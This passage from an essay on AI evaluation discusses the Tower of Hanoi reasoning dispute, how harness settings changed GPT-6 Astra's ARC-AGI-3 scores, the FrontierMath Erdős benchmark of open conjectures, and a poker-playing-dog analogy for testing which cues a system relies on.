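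Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were right. He took this to show that the models understood the solution and had failed only at typing out the long answer. But the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could have memorised. The Apple team make this point in explaining why they did not let the models use code. They compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration, and cite Searle's Chinese room as an example of correct output without comprehension.

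Much of this disagreement is about whether the puzzle was meant to test writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi or carrying out 255 moves without losing track of the disks. The 2025 models could generally do the first but not the second. This limitation matters for work with many dependent steps, but "the models can't reason" is too broad a description of it, because they generally knew how to solve the puzzle.

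### One model, two scores

The conditions of a test can still change a model's score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two headline scores for OpenAI's leading model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

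The scores come from two versions of the *harness*, the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long. The table shows scores for several levels of reasoning effort.

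| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score varied greatly with reasoning effort on the standard harness but hardly at all with OpenAI's features. It scored higher with those features and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The scores also reflect how many actions the player needed compared with people, so they are not percentages of games completed.

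OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

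Neither harness gives the model the answers, so the higher score isn't obviously a Clever Hans effect. The model worked out the preserved reasoning during the game. The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing the model with people, who remember what they were thinking, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with general human-level ability should manage with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

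Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but over a third of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

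In a run with OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, which would be hard to do by trying moves at random. ARC Prize also found that the model's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand. Together, these findings are good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, so the results don't show how well Astra would perform where the rules are vague or change along the way. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general human-level intelligence.

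### Problems without an answer key

Another way to exclude some cues is to set problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

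GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, so those successes were not flukes. It solved none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

This design removes several of the cues that affect ordinary benchmarks. The models had no existing answer to memorise and no options to compare. A model could guess whether a conjecture was true, but the guess got no credit without a proof, and a confident tone has no effect on the checker. The results also include the failures, which is unusual. The benchmark's paper, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about reports of AI solving open problems: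 "Successes are announced and failures are not."

A model could still take a shortcut if a conjecture was translated into Lean incorrectly, because it might then prove an easier statement than the one intended. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated for the benchmark, and the other 50 came from an existing public collection.

A proof can also be valid without containing a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Relying on known techniques affects how original the result is, but mathematicians do it all the time, and a system that finds the right combination for a problem has responded to features of the problem that matter.

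The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money before it can write the argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the proof ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A score of 3 per cent may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. These solutions don't change Astra's score, because they involved other systems and methods.

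Solving these mathematics problems is strong evidence that a model grasps them and some evidence that it grasps similar mathematics, but very little evidence that it reads an X-ray by looking at the lungs. A program can check every step of a proof, whereas a correct diagnosis will pass a check even if the system based it on lettering in the image that identifies the hospital. So a model might prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades and still rely on a cue like this in a task that junior doctors do every day.

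### A question that tests can answer

Evaluators can ask which features an AI's answer depends on, and over what range of cases, even though they can't settle the dispute between Searle and his critics. These questions would distinguish between three dogs who win equally often in ordinary games. One relies on a signaller who can see his cards and knows the rules, one has memorised the rank of every hand, and one works out ranks and odds from the rules.

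| Change to the game | Signalled dog | Dog with the memorised table | Dog who uses the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signaller leaves | Fails | Still ranks hands correctly | Still plays well |
| Twos become wild | Still plays well | Misranks most hands with a two | Plays well once he knows the change |
| Other players' hearts lie face up | Still plays well | Ranks hands correctly but ignores the change in odds | Adjusts his bets |

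An evaluator who tested the dogs only with wild cards would conclude that the signalled dog knew more about poker than the dog with the table. Removing the signaller would correct that mistake but would not distinguish the other two dogs. After making all three changes, the evaluator can describe each dog fairly precisely. For example, the dog with the table can rank standard five-card hands from the cards alone but can't adapt to new rules. Someone deciding whether to bet on that dog in a standard game could use this description without knowing whether he understands poker.
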